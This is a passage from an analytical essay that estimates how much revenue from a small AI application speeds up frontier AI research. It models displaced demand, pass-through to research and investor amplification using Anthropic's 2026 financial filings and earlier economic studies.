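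The labs' entry may have helped Spellbook find customers too. According to Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*, the company's weekly demonstrations for lawyers rose from about 200 to 450 after the news of Claude's legal tools. Not every demonstration leads to a sale, but the increase suggests that a lab's publicity can enlarge a market for everyone in it. Lawyers who became interested because of Claude would quite likely have bought another AI product if Spellbook had not existed, so they add more to Spellbook's revenue than to the labs'.

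Part of Spellbook's spending is on Claude Code, which its engineers use to write its software, rather than on serving customers. If the company did not exist, most of these engineers would presumably be using a similar tool in another job, so d should be close to one for this part.

Spending can shift quickly between labs. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), also using Ramp's data, reports that Anthropic's share of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time rose from about half to over 73% in ten weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that later in the year OpenAI's discounts drew business from Anthropic customers, including the coding company Replit and the software company Rippling.

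To a first approximation, moving a dollar from one lab to another does not change the pace of AI, though it can make some difference if the labs use the money differently. If one lab spends 50 cents of each extra dollar on stronger models and another spends 30, moving $1 million from the second to the first adds $200,000 to research. A dollar may also bring the next milestone forward by more at the leading lab than at one that is behind, although losing customers could push the leader to work faster. A builder who switches labs for a discount pays less, so the labs' combined income falls. For a small application, these differences are too uncertain to justify treating each lab separately.

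### Cursor and the use of open-weight models

As the calorie counter example showed, an application that runs on an open-weight model can leave the labs with less revenue than if it had never existed. This can happen even if the application moves only part of its work to such a model. Suppose a code editor pays frontier labs $100 million a year, and the labs would receive $60 million from its users if it did not exist. Its d is 0.6, and it adds $40 million to the labs' revenue. The company then trains its own model, starting from an open-weight one, and moves 80% of its spending to that model, so the labs now receive $20 million. If the users stay, the labs would still have received $60 million from them without the editor, so d is 3 and the editor reduces the labs' revenue by $40 million.

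The company's net effect on the labs' income is zero when its API bill equals the $60 million. Above that, the company still adds to their income, but less than it would without its own model. The calculation leaves out the new model's effect on AI progress, which could be considerable if the company becomes good enough at training models to compete with the labs.

Cursor is a more complicated case because its owner also develops AI. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, according to Shah and Kalia. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had released Grok 4.5 together in July. When Cursor sends a request to Grok instead of Claude, Anthropic loses a sale, but the request still goes to a company that develops advanced models. Counting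 only Cursor's payments to other labs would therefore miss the support for frontier AI that it has moved inside its own company.

Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models limit what labs can charge even without winning much of the market. This may be compatible with Lisk's finding that customers rarely switch between open and proprietary models. Labs may already be keeping their prices low enough to prevent switching, in which case weekly data would show very little of it. Lisk's data also end in February 2026. More recently, Semafor described open models as rapidly catching up at a fraction of the cost, and as attractive to companies because they can run them without sending data to a lab that might become a competitor. A builder who estimates d for the next few years should therefore put more users in the open-weight row than the 2025 data suggest.

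### Measuring displacement for a real product

A builder can begin by asking customers what they used before and what they would do if the product closed tomorrow, then weighting the answers by API spending. Suppose 900 light users would stop using AI, while 100 heavy users would switch to a rival that pays a frontier lab as much for each of them. If the heavy users account for 70% of API spending, d is 0.7, although only a tenth of the customers would switch. People are not very good at predicting what they would do, so their answers about what they used before may be more reliable.

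Outages show actual behaviour, but most customers will wait out an interruption of a few hours, so a short outage makes d look too low. A supplier's permanent withdrawal is more informative. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice, as The State of AI recounts. A sudden jump in the use of other models after such an abrupt cutoff would be fairly easy to interpret. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, so a researcher would have to start measuring at the announcement, before customers began to prepare. In both cases the application stays open and loses only some of its models. Such withdrawals would therefore show which models customers choose as replacements, and perhaps how many customers leave the application, but not where everyone would go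 if it disappeared.

Price changes have a different weakness, because the customers who leave when a subscription goes up by $2 are the ones who value the product least. More devoted customers may have no good substitute, and they often have the largest API bills. A company could raise the price for a random sample of customers and ask those who leave what they bought instead, but it would still learn little about those who stayed.

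A closure affects every customer, but products that close have usually been losing users for some time, and the remaining customers may be unusual. Someone who has counted calories with an app for two years will probably look for a replacement when it closes, but might never have started counting without the app. For a founder deciding whether to start a company, evidence from closures is therefore likely to make d look too high. A lab's published accounts will seldom help, because they would show only the loss of a very large customer. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and the rest came from millions of others.

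Demirer and colleagues say the ideal way to study switching between models would be to give access to some users at random and withhold it from others. An application with a waiting list could do almost exactly that. Suppose it admits a random half of the list and pays frontier labs $30 a year for each person admitted. Over the year, labs receive $50 for each admitted person and $35 for each person still waiting, counting all the AI products each person uses. The application has added $15 per admitted person, so d is 1 − 15/30, or 0.5. The researchers would need participants' payment records and a good idea of which models the other products use. They would also miss any rival that would have entered the market only if this application did not exist, so the true d could be somewhat higher.

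Without such an experiment, it is safer to use a range of values for d. The calorie counter's estimated gain of 55 seconds assumed a d of 0.6. The estimate becomes 82 seconds if d is 0.4 and 27 seconds if d is 0.8. Small errors in d matter most when nearly all the demand is displaced. For example, moving d from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the estimated gain.

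## What a frontier lab does with an extra dollar of API revenue

The imaginary calorie counter brings frontier labs $120,000 a year of new money. The labs can't put all of it into research, because they first have to run the models for the app's users. The fraction that does go into stronger models is the pass-through:

p = (1 − k − v) × r.

Here k is the share a cloud company keeps when it resells the model, v is the cost of answering the customer's requests, and r is the fraction of the remainder the lab spends on stronger models. The best public figures for v and r come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 and the amendment that followed a week later.

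### The average dollar

A builder who buys directly from a lab can set k to zero. For a builder who buys through Amazon or Google, k depends on the reseller's contract with the lab. Suppose it is 20 cents.

Herrera and Kahn report that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That makes v about 15 cents per dollar of revenue and leaves 85 cents, which matches the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

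Outside estimates of the margin had been much lower. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% for the second quarter, and the research group Epoch AI used press reports to put the 2025 margin at 40%. Serving costs did fall sharply relative to revenue over that time, but accounting may explain some of the gap. PitchBook inferred its figure from data on computing, and a lab that uses the same chips for customers and for research has to decide how to divide the cost between them. According to Parekh, Anthropic's total computing costs were 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. Counting all of that as serving would give a margin of 52%.

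Research costs are less certain because the reports conflict. Herrera and Kahn describe $9.7 billion of first-half spending as computing and infrastructure for research and development. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.945 billion as the company's entire computing expense for the same half. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, supports the smaller sum, since its nine-month figure minus its third-quarter figure is exactly $8.945 billion. So the $9.7 billion can't all be computing. It is probably the whole research and development expense, including staff, with computing accounting for about $6.5 billion of it. Confirming this inference from the totals would require the prospectus's breakdown of research expense.

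Rijo puts the operating loss for the half at $693 million, which makes it possible to work out the remaining costs. On the reading just given, Anthropic's money went as follows:

| Use | First half of 2026 | Per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | 15 cents |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion | 60 cents |
| Everything else | $4.9 billion | 30 cents |
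| All operating costs | $17.0 billion | 104 cents |

The cents don't add up exactly because of rounding. If Anthropic divided an extra dollar the same way, r would be 9.7/14.6, or 0.66. A dollar paid directly to the lab would then give a p of 0.56, and a dollar paid through the cloud company would give 0.43. Both values of p are probably too high, since a research and development department also builds products and studies safety.

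Dividing a lab's research spending by its revenue is not a substitute for these steps, because it doesn't show how much research an extra dollar of revenue causes. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025 and had revenue of $27 million, or nearly $7 of research computing per dollar earned. One more dollar of sales did not cause $7 of research, because investors were funding it. Anthropic's ratio was about 91 cents in 2025 and fell to about 40 cents in the first half of 2026, although it was spending far more on research by then.

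### Average and marginal margins

The *average margin* is the fraction of all revenue left after the cost of serving customers. The *marginal margin* is the fraction left from additional revenue:

- average margin = (revenue − serving cost) / revenue
- marginal margin = (added revenue − added serving cost) / added revenue.

A new application adds revenue, so p depends on the marginal margin, and Anthropic's recent accounts can support very different values for it.

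Comparing the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025 gives a high marginal margin of 91%. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the earlier period. Herrera and Kahn report that serving costs rose 135% over the year, so those costs must have started at about $1.0 billion. Revenue therefore grew by $15.1 billion while serving costs grew by $1.4 billion, or 9 cents per added dollar of revenue.

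The third quarter looks much worse. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that computing costs rose 77% from the second quarter, to $9.863 billion, while revenue rose 47%. Computing costs rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, so each added dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of added computing costs.

The totals don't show how much of the 80 cents went to research, so the margin on the extra revenue is uncertain. If all the new computing served customers, the margin was 20%. If serving still cost 15 cents per dollar, the margin was 85% and most of the new computing went to research.

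Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion, and the lab would have added 72 cents of computing per dollar of added revenue. A single new application doesn't cause the lab to cut everyone's prices, so an estimate of its effect should exclude those cuts.

Still, extra demand probably earned less than usual. Anthropic attributes the fall in its adjusted operating margin, from 19% to 15%, mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which it says costs "significantly more" than computing under long-term ones. (The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charitable charges but includes research costs, so it is not a serving margin.) A lab uses expensive short-term chips when demand exceeds what it planned for, and one more unplanned customer adds to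 that excess. To illustrate with invented multiples, if those chips cost twice as much as the usual ones, v rises from 15 cents to 30. If they cost three times as much, v rises to 45 cents, which still leaves more than half of the dollar.

This may not last, because Anthropic expects to replace the short-term computing with cheaper capacity as its dedicated data centres open. For an application that will run for several years, a v of 15 to 30 cents seems more reasonable than the worst quarter's figure.

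### Revenue and the research budget

The simplest view of r is that labs spend as much on research as their revenue allows. Anthropic's commitments are the best evidence for it. Rijo reports that the company has signed contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue. Customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for these commitments.

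A company that expected less revenue would presumably have signed for less computing. In a May 2026 interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that a lab that buys too much computing goes out of business, while one that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind the frontier.

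But the commitments don't show that research rises by a fixed amount with each dollar earned. They cover serving customers as well as research, and they are made before the revenue comes in. Tully reports that about 70% of a $630 billion group of these contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay for most of that capacity whether or not a particular application exists. Revenue this year can still affect future contracts.

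Spending on research computing rose from $4.1 billion in all of 2025 to about $6.5 billion in half of 2026, while revenue multiplied. But Parekh notes that Anthropic also took in $110.8 billion of financing in that half, so it is very hard to tell whether revenue or financing paid for the growth.

### A lab with more than $130 billion

Anthropic ended September with $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Sacra. Its operations had brought in $6.6 billion over nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

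The calorie counter's $120,000 is less than a millionth of those reserves. Anthropic is very unlikely to turn down a research project for lack of that sum, so the natural estimate of p for this year is zero or indistinguishable from zero.

Anthropic is short of chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the market for computing is "intensely competitive". Money can still get around the shortage to some extent, as the $5.0 billion of short-term computing shows. But Anthropic can already afford such computing and doesn't need another $120,000 to buy more.

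Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that shareholders should expect no dividends, so a dollar that Anthropic saves this year can still go to research later. The $130 billion would also cover less than two years of payments on the commitments at the rate due over the next twelve months.

Revenue may replace investors' money, which is a more serious problem for anyone who expects p to be high. A lab that earns an extra dollar might raise one dollar less in its next funding round and do the same research. In that case p is zero even in the long run. This seems more likely for a lab that investors are eager to fund than for one that already raises all it can.

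### When customers and researchers need the same chips

Extra demand can even slow research for a while. In a transcript of the same interview, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao explains that Anthropic uses its chips interchangeably for developing models, serving customers and its own staff's work. The episode notes, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), mention daily meetings to divide computing among these uses. Forlini adds that Anthropic spent years building software that places each job on a suitable chip.

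The calorie counter might launch in a month when every chip is busy. Its new demand needs $18,000 of computing a year, at 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If the lab takes that computing from research, it earns more money but its researchers have slightly less computing to work with. In that case, p is −0.15 for as long as the shortage lasts, or −0.30 if replacement chips cost twice as much.

This has a limit because, according to Rao, Anthropic won't let computing for model development fall below a minimum level, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Once research is down to that minimum, a new application can only take chips from other customers, who then wait or face tighter usage limits. The lab may then gain no extra revenue to pass through.

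Research is more likely to lose chips to a new application when demand is lower than the lab expected. Rao described planning for the top of the range of likely demand and then reassigning computing when actual demand falls short. Some of the spare chips can then go to research, and a new application would take a few of them back.

Rao also said that Anthropic could serve billions of dollars' worth of additional demand if it stopped its own employees from using its models. Anthropic chooses not to, because their use speeds up its research. A small new customer is therefore less likely to displace much research, and any research it did displace would probably resume within months, once more chips arrived.

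These three accounts of pass-through conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly apply to different periods. Over a few weeks, the supply of chips is fixed, so extra demand takes chips from other uses. Over a year, a rich lab can buy what it needs, and a small amount of extra revenue changes nothing. Over several years, the lab signs new contracts based on what it earns and expects to earn. A builder estimating p for a product that will last five years should give most weight to the multi-year account, while allowing for the possibility that revenue replaces investors' money.

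### OpenAI, Google and the companies that sell computing

OpenAI has been much further from covering its costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, so OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Close to half of its costs went to Microsoft. The published figures don't separate research from other costs, so they can't be used to calculate r.

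Whether such a large deficit makes p higher depends on whether OpenAI could have raised more. If it had raised all it could and was turning down research for lack of money, p would be higher. If investors were willing to cover whatever deficit it ran, an extra dollar of revenue would mainly have saved them a dollar.

Google can pay for AI research from advertising and its other businesses. Sacra notes that it can also build Gemini into Search, its office software, Android and Chrome, so it has uses for a stronger model that don't depend on outside developers. Revenue from a builder's API calls is therefore less likely to determine research spending at Google than at Anthropic, though it may still matter as evidence of demand when managers argue over how much to invest. p is probably lower for Google than for Anthropic, but this is a judgement about how large companies set budgets, not a measurement.

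Some of the money a builder pays one lab also reaches another. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Forlini describes as both its suppliers and its competitors. It also rents from SpaceX, which develops Grok. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term computing is about what SpaceX received in the third quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, though neither company's filing links the two figures.

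This adds a little to p for the labs as a group. Suppose that half of an extra dollar is eventually spent on computing, that the suppliers keep a fifth of that as profit, and that they spend half of that profit on stronger models. This adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 cents. The fractions are guesses, but the result is small compared with the uncertainty about r.

### A range for pass-through

For a small application that pays a lab like Anthropic over several years, p is probably between 0.1 and 0.6. The top of the range is close to the average share of a dollar paid directly to the lab that goes to stronger models. The bottom assumes that a cloud company keeps 20 cents of the dollar, serving the model costs 30 cents, and half of the remainder goes to stronger models, which gives a p of 0.25. It also assumes that three fifths of the money for stronger models only replaces what investors would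 have supplied, which lowers p to 0.1.

A reasonable working value is 0.4, based on a direct purchase, a serving cost of 20 cents and an r of 0.5. For the first year alone, zero is a better estimate, and the value could be slightly negative if chips are short.

The estimate of 55 seconds for the calorie counter assumed that p was 0.5 and added another 0.5 for investors. If the investors' part stays the same, the estimate is 33 seconds when p is 0.1, 49 seconds when p is 0.4, and 60 seconds when p is 0.6. So for this application, uncertainty about p matters less than uncertainty about d, which moved the estimate between 27 and 82 seconds.

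Quarterly data on how computing was split between customers and research would narrow the range for v and show whether research lost computing to customers when demand rose in the third quarter. The value of r is harder to measure, because labs raise research spending and revenue together. Researchers would need to see how a lab's research spending responds when its revenue changes for a reason unrelated to its research plans.

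Anthropic may provide a way to test whether API customers take chips from research, help pay for it, or both. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic cut off many of them at once, it would lose their revenue and get back the chips that served them. A rise in research computing over the following weeks would suggest that those customers had been taking chips from research. If Anthropic's research commitments a year or two later were smaller than planned, that would suggest that the customers' money had been paying for some of its research.

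## How investors and expected market size amplify revenue

A lab can also spend money from investors, who buy its shares because they expect many years of profit. A customer that increases the profit they expect may therefore bring in more capital than it ever pays the lab.

Estimates of investor amplification, a, usually start from a *revenue multiple*, which is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and investors value it at $200 billion, a multiple of 20. If it sells new shares worth 10% of the company, it raises $20 billion. Now suppose that customers bring it another $100 million a year. If the multiple stays at 20, the valuation rises to $202 billion and the same 10% raises $20.2 billion. The lab has gained $200 million of capital from $100 million of sales, or $2 for each dollar:

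added capital per dollar of revenue = multiple × fraction of the company sold.

Investors amplify the extra revenue only if they pay the usual multiple for it and the lab sells the same fraction of its equity at the higher price, and neither is certain.

### A model of one chatbot subscription

Michael Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, applied this reasoning to a person who pays for a chatbot. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025. It estimates how much the subscriber would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm of speeding up AI:

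donation per dollar = multiple × fraction raised × cost of cancelling all the harm / total spending by frontier AI companies.

Dickens used these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation added by $1 of revenue | about $7 | a typical start-up's multiple in 2025 |
| Capital raised, as a share of valuation | 5% to 20% | past funding of AI companies and start-ups |
| Frontier companies' spending in 2026 | $66 billion | money that three labs raised in 2025 |
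| Cost of cancelling all the harm | $300 million to $10 billion a year | 10 to 100 times current spending on AI safety |

If a lab is valued at 7 times its revenue, a dollar of subscription revenue leads the lab to spend an extra $0.35 to $1.40. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of 36 times its revenue. At that multiple, the extra spending is $1.80 to $7.20. Dickens thinks the multiple of 36 mostly reflects high hopes for future products, and so prefers 7 as the middle estimate.

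The $66 billion figure seems to be a mistake. Dickens counts $13 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion for xAI, then assumes these three make up half of the spending and the money lasts 18 months. That gives $84 billion a year, which would lower the donation by about a fifth.

Mid-range values of 10% and $3 billion give a donation of about 3 cents per dollar. Dickens's own model, which combines ranges of values instead of single ones, gives a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents.

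The mean and median differ so much because the model multiplies several uncertain numbers together. If three inputs are each equally likely to be a third of their middle value, equal to it, or three times it, the median of their product is the product of the middle values. But each input averages 1.44 times its middle value, so the product averages 1.44³, or 3 times its median. The few cases in which every input is high raise the mean much more than the cases in which every input is low reduce it, because the donation can't fall below zero.

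Dickens's mean of 87 cents is 14.5 times the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as products of this kind usually do, this ratio implies that 90% of them lie between about 0.1 cents and $2.70, and that only one in eight exceeds the mean. Using the top of every range in the table and a multiple of 36 gives only $1.09, so the mean must depend heavily on values outside the ranges Dickens wrote down.

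In principle, someone who cares about average harm should use the mean, but the mean depends on the part of the model with the least evidence. Much of the uncertainty is also about the cost of making AI safe, which doesn't affect how fast AI advances. For estimating speed, the useful part of the model is the extra spending of $0.35 to $1.40.

### Turning the model into a value for amplification

That range needs several corrections before it can serve as a value of a. Dickens treats the subscription as entirely new demand, but the formula for time gained already corrects for that by multiplying by 1 − d.

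Dickens also divides a company's total spending by the total spending of all the companies, which is consistent. But *a* covers only spending on stronger models. Research and development made up about 57% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. Applying that share lowers the range of $0.35–$1.40 to $0.20–$0.80, and the range at a multiple of 36 to roughly $1.00–$4.10.

The model leaves out what the lab spends from the subscription revenue itself. If the pass-through, p, is 0.4, the model omits 40 cents of each dollar, which is twice the low end of the corrected range. So the model may understate the effect of a new dollar, even though it overstates how many dollars are new.

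Its use of an average multiple is harder to correct. A lab's valuation includes customers it hasn't yet won and products it hasn't yet built, and one more subscriber doesn't bring a proportional share of those. The assumptions that PitchBook used to value Anthropic in June 2026 show how much difference this makes. They were a required return of 12% a year, long-run growth of 3%, and free cash flow (the cash left after all costs and investment) of 30 to 35 cents per dollar of revenue. On those terms a dollar of yearly revenue that grows at only 3% is worth

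0.30 / (0.12 − 0.03) = $3.33,

or $3.89 at 35 cents. Investors were then paying more than $20 per dollar of Anthropic's revenue. PitchBook calculated that this price made sense only if yearly revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. A calorie counter whose bill stays at $300,000 does little to fulfil that hope, so its revenue deserves a multiple of 3 or 4. A bill that investors expect to grow as fast as the lab itself would deserve the full multiple.

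### Anthropic's valuation and its revenue

Anthropic's funding announcements usually give a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, when its latest run rate was just over $5 billion. It raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a run rate of $14 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and $65 billion in May at a run rate above $47 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Its public offering in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Sacra estimates that its run rate was $80 billion at the end of October.

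| Date | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple | Capital raised | Share of valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 36 | $13 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | $30 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20 | $65 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | $1,500 billion | $80 billion | 19 | $117.6 billion | 7.8% |

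The multiple fell by almost half in fourteen months while the valuation rose eightfold. These valuations include the capital just raised. Without that capital, Anthropic's valuation rose by about $19 for each dollar added to its run rate between September and February, $16 between February and May, and $13 between May and November. These ratios are lower than the average multiples, as expected if part of the valuation doesn't depend on current sales.

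Even $13 may be too high an estimate of revenue's effect. Anthropic released better models over the same period, and better models increase sales and make investors more hopeful about later models. Some of the rise in valuation would then have happened without the sales.

The multiple also depends on the revenue figure. From Sacra's figures, Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, which makes the November multiple 43 instead of 19. Either multiple works, but a builder who uses a multiple of current run rate should apply it to the application's current yearly bill, not last year's. The valuation is also ambiguous. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* found that the prospectus supported either figure, probably because companies can include or exclude shares they have promised but not yet issued. The table uses the larger kind of figure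 because private funding rounds normally include those shares.

The last column supports Dickens's assumption that a lab raises 5% to 20% of its valuation. Anthropic raised between 6.7% and 7.9% in each round, near the bottom of that range. But it did so three times in 2026, for a total of about 22%. Dickens's range could describe one round or one year, which are very different for a lab that raises money this often.

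A steady share doesn't prove that a higher valuation makes the lab raise more. A lab might decide it needs $30 billion for chips and then sell however many shares that takes. If extra revenue raised its valuation by 1%, it would sell about 1% fewer shares, the existing owners would keep slightly more of the company, and research spending would not change. Then a is zero, whatever the multiple. The column would look the same if Anthropic's need for computing had grown about as fast as its valuation, which is quite possible, since both depend on how much people use its models.

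### What investors are paying for

If investors pay mainly for current revenue, an application's bill counts in full. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for valuing companies, thinks this is close to what happens. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), he distinguishes pricing a company from valuing it and argues that investors would price the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings using measures such as run rates. An investor who simply multiplies the run rate by 19 will pay $19 for a dollar of revenue that a careful valuation would put at $4.

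Other investors may care more about growth. Dickens grants that growth affects valuations more than revenue does, but replies that an extra dollar this year is also an extra dollar of growth over last year. This is true only in the first year that an application adds revenue. Suppose a lab's revenue would go from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million, growing 100% each year, and an application adds a steady $1 million from the second year. Growth in the second year rises to 101%. In the third year revenue goes from $201 million to $401 million, so growth falls to 99.5%. The application would therefore make the lab look better in the second year and worse in the third to investors who looked only at the growth rate.

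Some investors pay for capability that doesn't exist yet. PitchBook lists a $32 billion valuation for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab with no revenue, and a revenue multiple of 78 for xAI. Apps like calorie counters couldn't account for those valuations, however many there were. But a product such as ChatGPT, which changed expectations for a whole industry, can attract far more capital than any multiple of its own revenue would suggest.

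Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't settle which view is right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* puts OpenAI's latest private valuation target at $1.25 trillion. The same outlet reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, unchanged over two months, which gives a multiple of 25. Anthropic went public at a multiple of 19, although its run rate had risen from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. If growth alone set the multiple, Anthropic's should be higher. However, OpenAI's multiple is based on the valuation it hopes to get, and it has already lowered that target once.

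Valuations also move a lot while revenue hardly changes. In October, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reported one research firm's view that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion (1.8 times the October run rate), when others were talking of $2 trillion (25 times). A few weeks later, during a fall in AI shares, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) described a price range well below $2 trillion. Investors disagree much more about the future than about current sales. This makes even a large customer's effect on the price hard to detect, though it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

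### After the public offering

Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and about $91.6 billion of the proceeds went to the company. Earlier reports of $81.3 billion leave out shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. All seven sell chips, memory or computing, so they may have invested partly to support a customer. Their willingness to invest may depend as much on Anthropic's orders from them as on its sales.

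A rise in a lab's share price doesn't directly give the lab money, because when investors trade shares with one another, the seller gets the cash. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and were back to around $95 by the afternoon. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 and received nothing from the jump. EconoTimes reports that the shares then rose from roughly $82 to above $110 in the week to 1 December. With the 18 billion shares that a $1.5 trillion valuation implies, that rise added about $500 billion to Anthropic's valuation without directly increasing its research budget.

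The share price matters when the company sells more shares, pays staff with them or uses them to buy other companies. Anthropic may not need to sell more for a while. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the November proceeds, come to about $250 billion before fees and later spending. *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) notes that the offering covers the first year of computing costs but that much larger bills follow. Sacra puts the commitments falling due before 2031 at $447.5 billion. If revenue doesn't cover them, Anthropic will have to borrow or sell shares, and the share price will then affect how much it can spend.

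So a will probably be lower over the next year or two than it was in 2026, when Anthropic sold 22% of itself. A future sale of 8% a year, a multiple of 7 and a research share of 57% give

a = 7 × 0.08 × 0.57 = 0.32.

A working value of 0.3 seems reasonable, with a range from 0 to 2. The value is 0 if the lab raises a fixed sum. A value of 2 assumes a multiple of 16 and sales of 22% every year, which is hard to imagine lasting long. Another reason to stay well below 2 is that an investor who puts an extra $1 billion into Anthropic may take some of it from what would have gone to OpenAI, in which case the labs as a group gain less than Anthropic does.

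With p at 0.4, the calorie counter's gain is 22 seconds if a is zero, 38 seconds if a is 0.3 and a little over two minutes if a is 2. The value of a therefore matters more than the value of p, and is much harder to measure.

### How much research a larger market calls forth

Another approach ignores shares and valuations and asks how much more research companies do when they expect a larger market. Economists describe this with an elasticity, η, the percentage by which research rises when the expected market grows by 1%. If M is the labs' yearly revenue and S is their yearly research spending, then

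added research per dollar of new demand = η × S / M.

The best-known evidence comes from medicines. *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, uses shifts in market size that came from the ageing of the American population and so could not have been caused by drug research. As the large generation born after the Second World War reached middle age, the market for drugs taken by middle-aged people grew and the market for drugs taken by young people shrank. Acemoglu and Linn estimated the potential market for each category of drug from the ages of its users and the number and income of Americans at each age. They then compared changes in these markets with the new drugs that American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1% larger potential market was associated with 4% to 6% more new drugs.

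That is a very strong response, because if a market grows by 10% and the number of new drugs by 40%, each new drug earns about a fifth less revenue to cover its development. Companies could accept that only if earlier drugs had been very profitable or later ones were much cheaper to develop.

Pierre Dubois, Olivier de Mouzon, Fiona Scott Morton and Paul Seabright found a far lower figure in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015). They measured market size by a drug's expected revenue, used newer data from several countries, and counted only drugs with new active ingredients. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, which means one new drug requires about $2.5 billion of additional revenue. They compared this with accounting studies that put the cost of developing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion. If manufacturing and distribution take about half of revenue, the remaining $1.25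 billion is enough to cover that cost. This agreement with a separate kind of evidence is a good reason to prefer the lower estimate.

Expected sales should draw in AI research as they do drug research, but the size of the effect may differ. It could be larger in AI because a general-purpose model can serve calorie counters, lawyers and programmers at once, so new demand from any of them adds to the reward for the same research. A larger market for heart drugs, by contrast, has little effect on the reward for inventing a skin cream. But the effect could also be smaller in AI. A drug company can move scientists from skin creams to heart drugs, so part of the response within one category may be research taken from another. Frontier labs already work mostly on general models, so they would have to draw people and computing from outside, where both are scarce.

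A patent also protects a drug for years, whereas PitchBook estimates that a lead on AI benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months. The lab that pays for an advance therefore captures less of the market it creates. This should weaken labs' response to a larger market, although fear of falling behind may push them to spend more than their expected sales would justify.

Both drug studies count new drugs, not research dollars. A company that spends 10% more on research may find only 2% or 3% more drugs, because it tries the most promising ideas first. An elasticity of 0.23 may therefore already include diminishing returns. The formula for time gained accounts for those separately through e, the effectiveness of extra money, so using 0.23 with a low e may correct for them twice.

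For a rough calculation, EconoTimes gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, or $108 billion a year between them. This omits Google and the smaller labs, so it makes the response look somewhat too large. Labs also plan for the market they expect in several years, and a bill that doesn't grow will be a smaller part of it. The table keeps the placeholder of $100 billion for research and adds an illustrative future market of $400 billion:

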